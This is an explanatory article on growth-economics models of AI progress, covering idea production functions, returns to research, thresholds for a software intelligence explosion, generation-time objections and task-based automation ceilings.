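# Economic growth models of AI progress: efficiency, breadth of automation and the difficulty of new ideas

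## How growth theory describes the search for new ideas

Economic growth models of AI progress treat better AI as the output of research. They are based on theories that economists developed to explain why rich countries have kept getting richer for two centuries. These models matter more now because AI does a growing part of the research that produces its successors. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research brings better AI, progress could reinforce itself. It could also slow down, because each improvement tends to take more work than the last. The models put both effects into one equation so that researchers can compare their sizes.

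In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, technology improves at a rate the model does not explain. Economists spent the following decades trying to explain that improvement within their models. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) briefly recounts this history. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, people do research to find new ideas, and those ideas raise productivity. This kind of growth is called "endogenous" because it comes from activity the model describes.

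Ideas can drive growth in a way that machines cannot, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but the program they use only has to be written once. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a better training method can use it on every chip it owns.

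In Romer's model, the percentage growth rate depends on the number of researchers, so an economy that doubles its researchers should grow twice as fast from then on. Jones (1995) pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that this contradicts the record of the industrial economies, where research effort multiplied but growth rates did not rise correspondingly. Jones kept research as the source of growth but changed how past discoveries affect new ones. Nearly all the models of AI progress start from his revised model.

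### The equation and its symbols

Jones's equation, in the form that most of the AI papers use, is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Economists call this an idea production function. A is an index of the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort at that moment, which we can picture as a number of researchers. The constant δ is the amount that a single researcher adds to A per unit of time when A equals one.

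The exponents carry the economics. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another causes. One percent more research effort raises the pace of discovery by λ percent. One percent more technology raises it by 1−β percent, which can be a negative number. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

In this form, β measures idea difficulty. If research effort stays constant, each one percent rise in the level of technology lowers the growth rate by β percent.

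β reflects two opposing forces. Old discoveries help people make new ones, which economists call standing on shoulders, but people also tend to make the easy discoveries first. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares this second force to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If the forces cancel, β is 1, and a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year. If β is between 0 and 1, the yearly additions grow but the percentage growth rate still falls; at β = 0.5, A grows with the square of time. If β is above 1, the yearly additions shrink. In Romer's model β is 0, so a team of constant size produces exponential growth forever. Estimates of β range from about 0.2 for the density of computer chips to about 3 for the whole US economy in Jones.

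The parameter λ captures a separate problem, which is that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds the difficulty of coordinating them. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery.

An example shows why duplication and idea difficulty need separate symbols, λ and β. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a team of 1,000 working for one year raises A by δ times the square root of 1,000, or about 32δ. A team of 100 working for ten years raises it by 10δ a year, or 100δ in total, roughly three times as much for the same 1,000 researcher-years. Spreading the labour over more years reduces duplication, but it does not make new ideas easier to find, because idea difficulty depends on how much people have already found, not on how many are looking.

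### Steady growth and what it costs

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate g_R. What happens to technology? Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation gives

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

and differentiating with respect to time gives

(rate of change of ln g_A) = λ g_R − β g_A

On a balanced growth path, a period in which every quantity grows at a constant rate, g_A does not change, so the left side is zero. That leaves

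β g_A = λ g_R

The economy also moves towards this path by itself. If technology grows faster than it would on the path, the right side of the previous line turns negative and growth slows. Growth picks up if technology grows more slowly than that.

The simplest case is λ = β = 1, where the original equation simplifies to dA/dt = δR. If A starts at 1 and the team is just large enough to add 1 each year, A rises in a straight line through 1, 2, 3 and 4. Growth is 100 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the second, and by the tenth year the same team, working just as hard, adds 10 percent. If the team instead doubles every year, it adds 1, then 2, then 4, and A runs 1, 2, 4, 8. Technology then doubles yearly because effort does, but the tenth doubling takes 512 times as many researchers as the first.

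Other parameter values change this exchange rate. In log points, a continuous measure of growth, doubling every year is a rate of 0.69. If effort doubles yearly, with β = 2 and λ still at 1, technology grows at half that rate, or about 41 percent a year. Setting λ = 0.5 and β = 1 gives the same result. We can therefore estimate only the ratio λ/β from a record of steady growth, not the separate effects of duplication (λ) and idea difficulty (β). This ratio is called returns to research, or r, and on a balanced path it equals the number of times technology doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same relation to estimate the model's parameters from observed growth rates.

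In an economy of human researchers where a fixed share of people do research, g_R equals population growth, so the balanced-path result implies that technology cannot grow steadily unless the population does. Better researchers are only a limited substitute for more researchers. Jones argues that twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive, but giving the next generation the same schooling does not raise productivity further.

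### What changes when AI does the research

With human researchers, A has almost no effect on R, but with AI researchers it does. The research labour that AI supplies depends on how much computing power, or compute, a developer has for running AI models, and on how much useful work the models do per unit of compute. The product of the two is effective compute, X, which Tadepalli counts in researcher-equivalents. Better technology raises X, and X is part of R. A therefore enters the equation twice, through the difficulty of new ideas and through the size of the workforce.

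Suppose λ and β are both still 1, but AI does all the research and A measures how much research each chip supports. In the first year, A rises from 1 to 2. The same chips can then run twice as many automated researchers, who add 2 to A in the second year and 4 in the third. A therefore doubles every year with a fixed stock of chips, whereas a fixed number of human researchers produced only linear growth. If λ or β differed slightly from 1, the growth rate would rise or fall over time.

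Duplication may be a bigger problem for an AI workforce than for any human one, because the AI researchers would all arrive at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The leading companies employ thousands today. A thousandfold increase in R speeds up discovery a thousandfold if λ is 1, but only about 32-fold if λ is 0.5.

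All this assumes that AI can do every research task. While it cannot, three effects set the pace.

Efficiency is the useful research output that AI delivers per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. It rises, for example, when a model writes the same code with half the compute. Breadth of automation, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. It rises when a model becomes able to do a new task, such as choosing which experiment to run. Idea difficulty, β, offsets gains in both. In Jones's equation, R is a single number, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Task-based models drop that assumption. The distinction between efficiency and breadth matters in these models because the work that AI cannot do may hold back everything else.

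The boundary between efficiency and breadth is partly a convention. If a new model writes better code than its predecessor at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because within one task higher quality is interchangeable with lower cost. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier analysis from the research group Forethought, puts it under "capability improvements", together with entirely new abilities. Tadepalli's boundary is more useful for these models because it leaves breadth with a single meaning, but figures from papers that draw the boundary elsewhere may not be directly comparable.

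Compute also has three uses. Inference compute runs finished models and so supplies AI labour. Training compute creates the models. Experiment compute tests research ideas, for instance by training small models with and without a proposed change. A developer has to split its chips among these uses, and a shortage in any one could slow progress in a different way. Tadepalli's model covers only inference compute, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes all three separately.

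Efficiency gains in inference and training affect research effort differently. Halving the compute needed to run a model lets the developer run twice as many automated researchers. A developer that needs half the compute to train a model can instead train a more capable one, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. For training, Chan and colleagues assume that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

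### The meaning of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with compute and human researchers held fixed. Software here means nearly everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data, and the tools around a model. Holding compute fixed isolates the fastest feedback loop, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware has to be manufactured first. Compute will keep growing, as Forethought notes, so an intelligence explosion of some kind is more likely than the fixed-compute test alone implies.

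Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes by how the growth rate of A changes as A rises. If the growth rate falls, progress fades, although technology still advances, as on the straight line above. If it stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises, progress accelerates. A one-off jump in the growth rate does not count as acceleration. A company that replaced its staff with ten times as many automated researchers would speed up at once but might then slow down year after year. Tadepalli rules out such cases by requiring that each further one percent increase in A raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however high A climbs.

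Taken literally, equations like Jones's imply the absurd result that A reaches infinity by a definite date whenever its growth rate rises with a power of A. This result comes from the choice of a power function rather than from acceleration itself. Ord gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A, which outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. An accelerating curve can still describe a stretch of AI progress well, just as an exponential curve can describe the early spread of an animal population that later levels off. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below one because computation has physical limits. The equation cannot be used to determine how much progress comes before then, and the practical stakes depend largely on that amount.

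Papers use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for cases that reach infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for what Forethought and Tadepalli call a software intelligence explosion.

### One equation in several notations

The symbols also vary from paper to paper. Many economists write the exponent on A as φ, where φ = 1 − β, so a φ of −2 is equivalent to a β of 3. The letter r is more confusing because it stands for two different quantities. In Chan and colleagues, r is the ratio λ/β. In Ord, it is the whole exponent on A after AI labour enters, 1 + λ − β. Under both definitions, growth accelerates when r is above one, but their values generally differ. For example, when λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, r is 2 in Chan and colleagues and 1.6 in Ord.

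| Source | What A measures | Research effort | Direct exponent on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *Growth and Ideas* | Stock of ideas | L_A or H_A | φ |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability | L | 1 − β |
| Chan and colleagues | Software quality, in practice inference or training efficiency | E | 1 − β |
| Ord | Cognitive capability in general, computational efficiency in the AI labour model | L | 1 − β |
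| Tadepalli | An abstract level without natural units, which determines both efficiency and breadth | R | 1 − β |

Differences in how papers define A matter more than differences in notation, because they change the size of β. Suppose one economist measures technology by A and another by its square. Over the same history, the second measure grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and its β is half as large. A β of 1 in one paper and a β of 0.5 in another may therefore describe the same difficulty of finding ideas, so comparing them requires checking what A measures in each paper.

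## The view that efficiency and harder ideas decide the outcome

Once AI can do every task in AI research, automation cannot get any broader, but efficiency can keep rising and new ideas still get harder to find. On one influential view, these two effects determine whether progress speeds up or fades. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for this view in the Forethought analysis of March 2025. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast and how far progress would go.

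Eth and Davidson start with an imaginary research programme in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. If the requirement instead rises from 2 papers to 3 and then to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about five weeks. If that pattern continued, efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months.

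Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates only in the second case, where each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### Deriving the threshold

The general argument starts from the idea production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β). When AI does all the research, research effort is simply effective compute, the product of inference compute, C, and the research labour that each unit of it supplies, A:

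R = C × A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A is now larger by λ, because a higher A also means a larger workforce. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Compute is fixed, so only the last factor changes. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one. If r equals one, A grows exponentially. If r is below one, growth slows.

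How quickly progress speeds up or slows down depends on the difference between λ and β, because each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson leave duplication out, which amounts to setting λ to 1. An r of 0.7 then makes each doubling take 35 percent longer than the last, and an r of 3 makes it 37 percent shorter. Duplication makes both changes more gradual. With λ at 0.5, the same values of r would make each doubling 16 percent longer or 21 percent shorter.

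This argument is appealing largely because researchers can test it in advance. The value of r describes how software responds to research effort, whether from humans or AI, so the record of human research already contains evidence about it. The argument also doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough, since ordinary improvements are enough if they add to the workforce faster than they use up the easy ideas.

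### Likelihood, speed and size

Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly 0.5 to 2 once hardware stops growing, and they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent. If one happened, they think software could soon double every few days or faster, compared with every few months when they wrote.

Software progress could be fast at first even if it then slowed down. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly to a year of AI progress in 2025 from software and hardware together. The difference is that it would start from systems already able to do all AI research.

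Davidson and Houlden simulate the argument with three additions: a one-off jump in speed when full automation arrives, a role for experiment compute, and a ceiling on how good software can get. They define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

Davidson and Houlden model research effort as a combination of labour and experiment compute. They weight the two equally, so a one percent increase in labour raises research effort by half a percent. This weight of 0.5 multiplies λ in the formula for r. With their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, r is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.25, or 1.2. They put the probability that r exceeds one at about 60 percent.

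The same values give an estimate of the initial jump. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. If each also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because a researcher who works faster does not duplicate anyone else's work. Together the two effects make progress 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements.

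The ceiling is the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, AI training could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before it matches human learning. They add a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material and learning methods unavailable to biological brains. As software approaches this ceiling, r falls steadily to zero.

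Their simulation gives these probabilities, measured in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They assume that software and compute have each recently supplied half of AI progress. Achieving three years' worth of overall progress through software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

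Surprisingly little of this comes from the feedback loop at the median values. The initial jump cuts the software doubling time from three months to about 11 days. If we run the paper's equations forward from there, r drops below one after about eight doublings, when progress is only about a sixth faster than just after the jump. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 26 times, which is six and a half years of progress at the old pace. If progress had stayed eight times faster all year, software would have doubled 32 times.

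The 60 percent figure is thus mostly a forecast of the initial jump rather than of self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback loop matters much more for the chance of ten years of progress in one. Davidson and Houlden say this would require the ceiling to be more than ten factors of ten away and r to stay favourable until software gets close to it. They find this plausible but unlikely.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* may understate the probability of the most dramatic explosions. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one of its authors agreed that the uncertainty about the ceiling is far wider than the simulation allows. A wider range would raise that probability.

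### Two readings of A

Whether the step R = C × A holds depends on what A measures. Chan and colleagues consider two interpretations of A in the supplement to their September 2026 paper.

If A is inference efficiency, the step needs no further assumption. If A is training efficiency, the gains go into a more capable model, and the step holds only if doubling A has exactly the same effect as doubling the number of researchers.

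The assumption matters because existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Suppose doubling training efficiency has the same effect as m doublings of the workforce. Research effort then rises with A^m, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(mλ−β). Progress accelerates if m × r exceeds one. Chan and colleagues set m to 1. Davidson and Houlden put it at about 2, after weighing an estimate of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments against one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

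A developer could also use better training methods to make a model of the same ability smaller and cheaper to run. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency would then make the model two to four times cheaper to run, which puts m between 0.5 and 1. With an r of 1.4, their starting estimate from image recognition, m × r could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.8 depending on m, so the same historical record can imply either a fizzle or a rapid explosion. Better measurements of r would not settle the question unless researchers also learned how much research a more capable model can do.

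### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example of how quickly progress could accelerate. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

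For the growth rate to increase tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is a recent estimate of how fast software improvements double training efficiency. The nine doublings together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

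The same equation reaches infinity only two months later, at about month 19. This is typical of curves of this shape. The inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line, so when growth is ten times faster than at the start, 90 percent of the time to the asymptote has passed. The equation is therefore least trustworthy just after the example stops.

The example is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump that a vastly larger research workforce would bring.

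It is generous in another respect, because a λ of 1.40 is above the usual ceiling of one. At that value, ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times faster, so they would have to help each other much more than they duplicate each other's work.

An estimate that puts λ too high probably puts β too high as well, because records of steady growth constrain the ratio of λ to β much better than either value alone. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would bring r just below one and remove the acceleration, but that probably overcorrects. If both fall together and r stays at 1.39, progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months with λ at 1, and after about 44 months with λ at 0.5. The 17-month figure therefore depends on an unusually high λ.

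Chan and colleagues also caution, more generally, that nobody knows whether equations of this kind still hold when the research workforce grows many times larger within months. Economists have checked them against economies that grow by a few percent a year.

### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

Chan and colleagues question whether research labour simply adds up, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. A thousand competent researchers could run every experiment on a list without noticing that the most important one is missing. If research works like this, running more copies of the same AI would eventually add very little.

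One reply is that a model based on efficiency alone gives a lower bound on the speed of progress. Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. A real developer could also have them make AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought more progress. This extra option cannot make the best available path slower. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude, in discussing r, that if quality matters more than numbers, capability improvements add more to research effort than their linear assumption implies.

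This reply is sound if AI can do all the research. Extra copies of an expert then help, even if one genius would help more. But if the first automated researchers lack an ability the work requires, R no longer equals C × A, so the lower bound does not apply. The bound is also not very high. Counting only efficiency improvements, Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 1 and 2, and at the bottom of that range progress would be exponential, at a constant growth rate.

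Eth and Davidson try to include quality by converting it into an equivalent number of researchers. They count an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI workforce's research output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This works well for moderate improvements, but it fails in the case the objection describes, where no number of weak researchers can match a strong one and so no conversion is possible.

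The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the AI 2027 scenario, gives more separate attention to quality, particularly to research taste, which is the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Its 2025 forecast, as Davidson and Houlden describe it, has several milestones. A "superhuman coder" matches the best human programmers but has weaker research taste. A "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the best human researchers. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human expert by twice as much as that expert exceeds a typical one at a leading AI company.

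The forecasters expect the superhuman coder to make progress 5 times faster and the superhuman AI researcher to make it 417 times faster. The superhuman coder already surpasses humans at coding, so much of the difference presumably comes from better research judgement. If these estimates are right, a model that only counts copies would miss most of the acceleration. The forecasters' method also relies less on r. They start with how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI help, then adjust for AI speeding up the work.

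The median forecast in AI 2027 is eight months from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden translate this into about six years of progress at the recent pace. They estimate very roughly that their simulation gives a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median. The two forecasts disagree less than one might expect from such different methods, but this does not confirm either of them. The 417-fold figure is a judgement about systems that did not exist in 2025, and Davidson and Houlden's translation depends on a guess about how much compute it takes to move up the ranks of human experts.

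### The time each round takes

In August 2026, Ord objected mainly to the prediction that A reaches infinity by a definite date whenever its exponent is above one. Ord uses r for this exponent, not for the ratio λ/β. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, with the weight on labour included, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05.

In Ord's counterexample, dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises with A. But log A grows only exponentially, so A stays finite. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three.

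Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord accepts that this is a narrow case. Even a little duplicated work or difficulty in finding ideas could push growth back below the rate this equation gives, so the case would matter little on its own.

The argument about time makes the case much broader. AI improves in rounds, in which researchers develop a better method, train a model with it, and then put the new model to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A differential equation leaves out this delay because it assumes that every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately.

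Suppose A grows by A² in each round and each round takes a year. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. The results differ because the differential equation allows infinitely many rounds of improvement within that year.

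Progress can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Getting shorter each time is not enough, because if the rounds last one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit.

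A can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough. If they do, even adding 1 to A each round is enough, so the size of each improvement hardly matters.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some generations are already short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But these short generations cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Designing a better way to train large models takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

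Chan and colleagues' example shows how soon this could matter. When progress is ten times faster, A doubles about every two weeks. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. If each improvement still needed a run of that length, every new model would have to be about 100 times better than the last to keep that pace. Otherwise, developers would have to shorten the runs or improve existing models without retraining them.

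Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this problem and suggest that a developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes 90 percent as long, the limit is 20 months.

Davidson and Houlden test a similar idea by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosion in their simulation, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles, or about six times if training runs also have to get shorter. The overall probabilities barely change. This answers the objection for a limited period of acceleration, but not for an unlimited one, because training runs eventually cannot get any shorter.

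Ord's objection therefore counts only against the asymptote, since progress can still accelerate for a long time before it reaches a minimum generation time. Davidson and Houlden do not need an asymptote, because growth in their model reaches a software ceiling first. Ord suggests that growth might become a very fast exponential once it reaches the minimum generation time, with each round multiplying A by the same factor, and later level off as AI approaches the limits of what is possible.

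The objection does weaken the conclusions we can draw from a measured value of r. Whether growth approaches an asymptote depends on the whole future relationship between A and its rate of improvement, but measurements cover only a short stretch of it. An r above one is evidence that progress is accelerating over that stretch, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

Progress can also be dangerous without accelerating continuously. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and keeps it at that speed. The growth curve would have the same shape as before, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

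## The view that unautomated tasks set the pace

The feedback loop between efficiency and research effort requires AI that can do every research task. Until then, people have to do the tasks AI can't. Many growth economists think those tasks set the pace of research, however cheap and plentiful AI labour becomes for the others.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017; final version 2019) introduced the model that most of this work starts from. It treats AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the industrial revolution, which allows a comparison between the model and history. The puzzle is why growth in the industrial economies has not kept speeding up, even though machines have taken over one task after another for 150 years.

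### Why plenty in one task makes the others matter more

Production in the model consists of a large number of tasks. A worker can do any of them, and a machine can do the ones that firms have automated. Let α be the automated share, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. If both spread evenly over their tasks, each automated task gets K/α machines and each remaining task gets L/(1−α) workers. Output is then

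Y = A [α (K/α)^ρ + (1−α) (L/(1−α))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here A is the general productivity of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Aghion and colleagues assume that σ is below one, which makes tasks complements and ρ negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so as machines multiply, their term becomes negligible and the workers' term determines output.

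At σ = 0.5, the bracket works like an average speed. A driver who covers half of a route at 30 kilometres an hour can't average more than 60 for the whole route, however fast they drive the other half.

The same equation produces what economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, including many services, take up more of it. In the model, the ratio of machines' income to workers' income is

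(α/(1−α))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, doubling the number of machines per worker halves the ratio of machine income to worker income, because the price of what machines make falls faster than its quantity rises. Automating more tasks pushes the ratio back up. An economy can therefore automate steadily for a very long time while workers keep most of the income. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

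### Steady growth, faster growth and singularities

If firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which raises their contribution to output at a rate of θ/(1−σ). In one simulation, growth settles at 2 percent a year and machines' share of income at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly every task. This result is the model's explanation for the historical puzzle, and it holds only if θ is not too high relative to investment. If automation is fast enough, machines' share of income approaches 100 percent and workers no longer limit growth.

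Growth can also speed up gradually if machines keep improving and firms automate just fast enough to hold machines' share of income constant. Once machines do every task in producing goods, output is A × K, and continued progress in A makes the growth rate rise exponentially, though it stays finite at every date.

The most extreme case comes from automating research. Let A now be the stock of ideas, with each worker producing A units of output. If machines do all the research, the idea production function becomes

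dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

A richer economy builds more machines, and those machines find more ideas. A reaches infinity in finite time if β is below one. This is the threshold λ > β from the efficiency models with λ set to one, but here the workforce grows because the economy can afford more machines rather than because each chip does more.

If machines do only part of the research, there is no such explosion as long as σ is below one. A single burst of automation raises research effort once and leaves the long-run growth rate where it was. Continuous automation does raise that rate:

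g_A = (θ/(1−σ) + n) / β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. The share of tasks that machines already do, α, does not appear in this formula. Only the speed at which they take over the rest does.

Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, illustrates this with a world in which each step in technology takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, it doubles every century, so technology advances one step per century. If robots also take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the human labour available for each remaining task grows by 3 percent a year. A step then takes 23 years, whether robots do 1 percent of the work or 99 percent. Clancy's inventors cannot make up for less of one task with more of another, which amounts to σ = 0. At σ = 0.5, the same rate of automation would shorten a step to about 13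 years.

The result changes if σ equals one, because abundant machines can then make up for scarce people without limit. Aghion and colleagues show that growth in this case reaches infinity in finite time if

[s/(1−a)] × [b/β] > 1

where a is the automated share of goods production, b is the automated share of research, and s is the percentage rise in output from one percent more ideas. The condition combines the automation of goods, the automation of research and the returns to knowledge, and strength in one can offset weakness in another. If machines do half of each kind of work and β is 0.5, any s above 0.5 is enough.

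Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add an innovation sector to a task model and also find that enough automation can produce a singularity. They focus on whether machines ever automate every task. They rank tasks by complexity, for instance by the amount of computation a machine needs for them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which is the steady case above. But the brain's computing capacity is finite, so the complexity of human tasks may have an upper limit, which machines would reach by a definite date. In simulations where that takes 20 years or 5, output grows roughly ten times as fast as in the steady case and wages collapse.

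### The ceiling on research

The task model also gives a definite limit on what unlimited AI labour can do for research. Let X be effective compute and L the number of human researchers. Research effort is

R = [α (X/α)^ρ + (1−α) (L/(1−α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If X grows without limit, the first term goes to zero and what remains is

R = L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without AI, R would equal L, so the factor after L is the most AI can multiply research effort by while people still have to do a share 1−α of the tasks.

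If α = 0.9 and σ = 0, the ceiling is 10 times human-only research. This gain comes entirely from people leaving nine tenths of the tasks to AI, which puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. The ceiling rises to 100 times at σ = 0.5 and about 370 times at σ = 0.61, because abundant AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. For example, a team with unlimited AI data analysis may need fewer experiments per discovery.

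| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 10 billion |

σ matters so much because it sits in the exponent, 1/(1−σ), which goes to infinity as σ approaches one. At σ = 0.8 the ceiling exists on paper but would hardly restrain anyone. An error of 0.1 in σ, which is small by the standards of economic measurement, can change the ceiling several times over.

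The formula also shows when efficiency gains stop helping much. At α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, AI labour equal to 81 times the human workforce brings research effort to half of its ceiling. At 1,000 times the human workforce, effort reaches 92 percent of the ceiling, and doubling AI labour adds only 4 percent. Raising α to 0.95 instead would more than triple research effort. Tadepalli's two-condition model builds on this by letting better technology raise α.

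Progress can be fast even with a ceiling on effort, because a hundredfold rise in R would speed up discovery a great deal despite heavy duplication. But once R reaches the ceiling, it stays there until α rises, and growth slows again.

### Seventy years of automation in the United States

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to quantify this view. Jones and Tonetti first ask how much of past American growth came from automation. They measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more machines and workers do not explain.

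One of their results is that automating a task contributes nothing in itself. A firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine is equally cheap, so the switch saves no money at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker mostly does not.

To measure this, Jones and Tonetti needed a record of which tasks machines did in each decade. None exists, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool, to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

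In their calculation for private business, the productivity term attached to labour grew by 2.3 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, crowding workers into fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1 points a year for all other sources combined, including people getting better at their tasks. Improvements in machines must therefore account for nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. Since only about 35 percent of income goes to machines, they must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

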